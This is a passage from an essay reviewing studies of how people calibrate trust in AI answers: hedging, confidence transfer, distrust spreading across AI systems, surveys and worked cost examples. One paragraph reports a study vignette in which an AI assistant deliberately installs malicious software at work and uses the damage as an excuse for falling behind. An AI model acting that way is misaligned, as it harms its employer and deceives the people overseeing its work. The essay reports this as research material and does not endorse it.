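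When people do see evidence of an AI's accuracy, they use it cautiously. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If the evidence should lower a user's estimate from 80% to 60%, for example, the user might stop at 70%. In the checking example, such a user could go on accepting answers well after the error rate has passed one in ten.

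### Do hedged answers help?

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two recent studies in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could raise users' trust and satisfaction as well as their accuracy. But hedges that don't track errors can be worse for a trusting user than no hedges at all. Suppose the AI in the checking example says "unsure" on 40 of its 100 answers, picked at random. Eight of those are wrong, and so are 12 of the 60 "sure" ones. A user who checks only the unsure answers spends 40 on checks and loses 120 to errors, a total of 160, compared with 100 for checking everything.

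The effect of an AI's hedges also depends on where it puts them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which an AI's answers marked uncertainty about single tokens (words or parts of words), about the relations stated in the answer, or about the answer as a whole. Marking single tokens made people agree with the AI more, and the researchers warn that such marks can increase agreement without helping people detect errors. Marking relations made people click fewer links, run fewer web searches, and report relying on the AI more. Marking relations or whole answers also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but marking single tokens didn't.

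Marking some words as doubtful can warn users about those words and also reassure them about the rest, because they may assume that the unmarked words have been checked. That assumption is reasonable if the marks are accurate, and it saves users from checking the unmarked words themselves, but they have to know that the marks are accurate.

Confidence also spreads from the AI to the user. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it, and feedback reduced the effect without removing it. This can let an AI's overconfidence go unnoticed, because users who feel sure have less reason to check its claims.

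### Does one AI's error lower trust in others?

Unlike animals that can't tell callers apart, people know which AI product they are using, but they still seem to judge AI systems partly as a group. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked about 700 people to read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. People who read that the assistant was a chatbot thought worse of chatbot assistants in general, and people who read that it was a person thought worse of human assistants in general, to about the same degree.

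A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans as a whole. Readers still thought worse of all AIs after one had misbehaved, but a person's misconduct did not change their view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

Distrust caused by ordinary mistakes seems to spread in the same way. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found in four experiments that an AI's error lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a comparable human error lowered their opinion of other humans, apparently because people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Richardson and colleagues that comes closer to measuring behaviour, in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues'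 own experiment found a milder spillover within one AI system. When a participant's estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, although accuracy on the first task told them nothing about accuracy on the second.

Most of this work measures opinions after a short story, and those opinions may not change what people do with the next answer. If they did, people who judged all AIs alike would benefit less from an accurate one. Suppose one AI is right on 70 of 100 answers and another on 95, and both always sound sure. Checking an answer loses the user 1 point, and accepting a wrong one loses 10. A user who knows these rates checks all of the first AI's answers, losing 100 points, and accepts all of the second's, losing 50. A user who thinks both are right 82.5% of the time checks everything and loses 200 points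 instead of 150, so the second AI's greater accuracy brings no extra benefit.

### Is trust falling as use grows?

Surveys show that Americans are using AI more but remain suspicious of it. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) found continued scepticism about AI, even as daily chatbot use rose from 6% of American adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026 and daily use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

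Other polls from the summer of 2026 had similar results. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Pew Research survey in which most adults had a negative view of AI while using it more than ever. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many people regularly used AI, including for questions about health and budgeting, despite high levels of concern and dislike of AI companies.

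These figures don't show that people are discounting AI's answers. Someone can dislike AI companies, or fear what AI will do to society, and still believe what a chatbot says about a headache. None of these surveys shows whether people who use AI more come to trust its answers less.

Behaviour can also contradict what people say. In a study described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI's summary of its reviews than after reading one written by a human. The AI gave made-up information 60% of the time when researchers asked it about the products. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of participants with the always-wrong adviser took its advice on the fifth question, yet the group afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

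The participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment could correct for an overconfident AI because they found out the truth every time. Outside the experiment, that feedback may be harder to get. In AP-NORC's survey, only 37% of adults said it was easy to know whether information is true, a share that has changed little since 2024. People who rarely find out the truth are more likely to keep believing an overconfident AI than to learn to discount it.

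### When would distrust waste good advice?

Distrust becomes the worse mistake when an AI is more accurate than its user thinks. In the checking example, an AI that always sounds sure is worth checking only if it is wrong more than one time in ten. Suppose a new version is right on 95 of 100 answers. Accepting them all leads to a loss of 50, but a user who keeps checking everything still loses 100. The new version sounds just as sure as the old one, so the user has to learn about the improvement in some other way.

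Visible errors could also make people distrust an algorithm too much. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier work on "algorithm aversion", in which seeing a few errors lowered people's trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, even when the algorithm was better than the alternative. This seems to conflict with their own finding that people update too slowly. The difference may come from what the errors looked like or how people expected a machine to perform.

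*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, reports an experiment with 577 people and an AI that drew diagrams. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy diagrams reduced use no more than errors on hard ones, though failures on easy tasks might be expected to damage trust more.

Ignoring an AI needs much stronger justification than checking it. Suppose the user can't check, and would get only 50 of the 100 questions right alone, close to the 49% that participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues scored before taking advice. The user loses 200 by following the AI that is right 80 times, and 500 by ignoring it. An overconfident AI can therefore be well worth following even when all its claims deserve less belief than its tone suggests.

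A distrustful user who checks every answer sees how often the AI is right, and can regain trust and stop checking when it improves. But a user who stops asking never sees the improvement, like a receiver who drops a sender after a single error.
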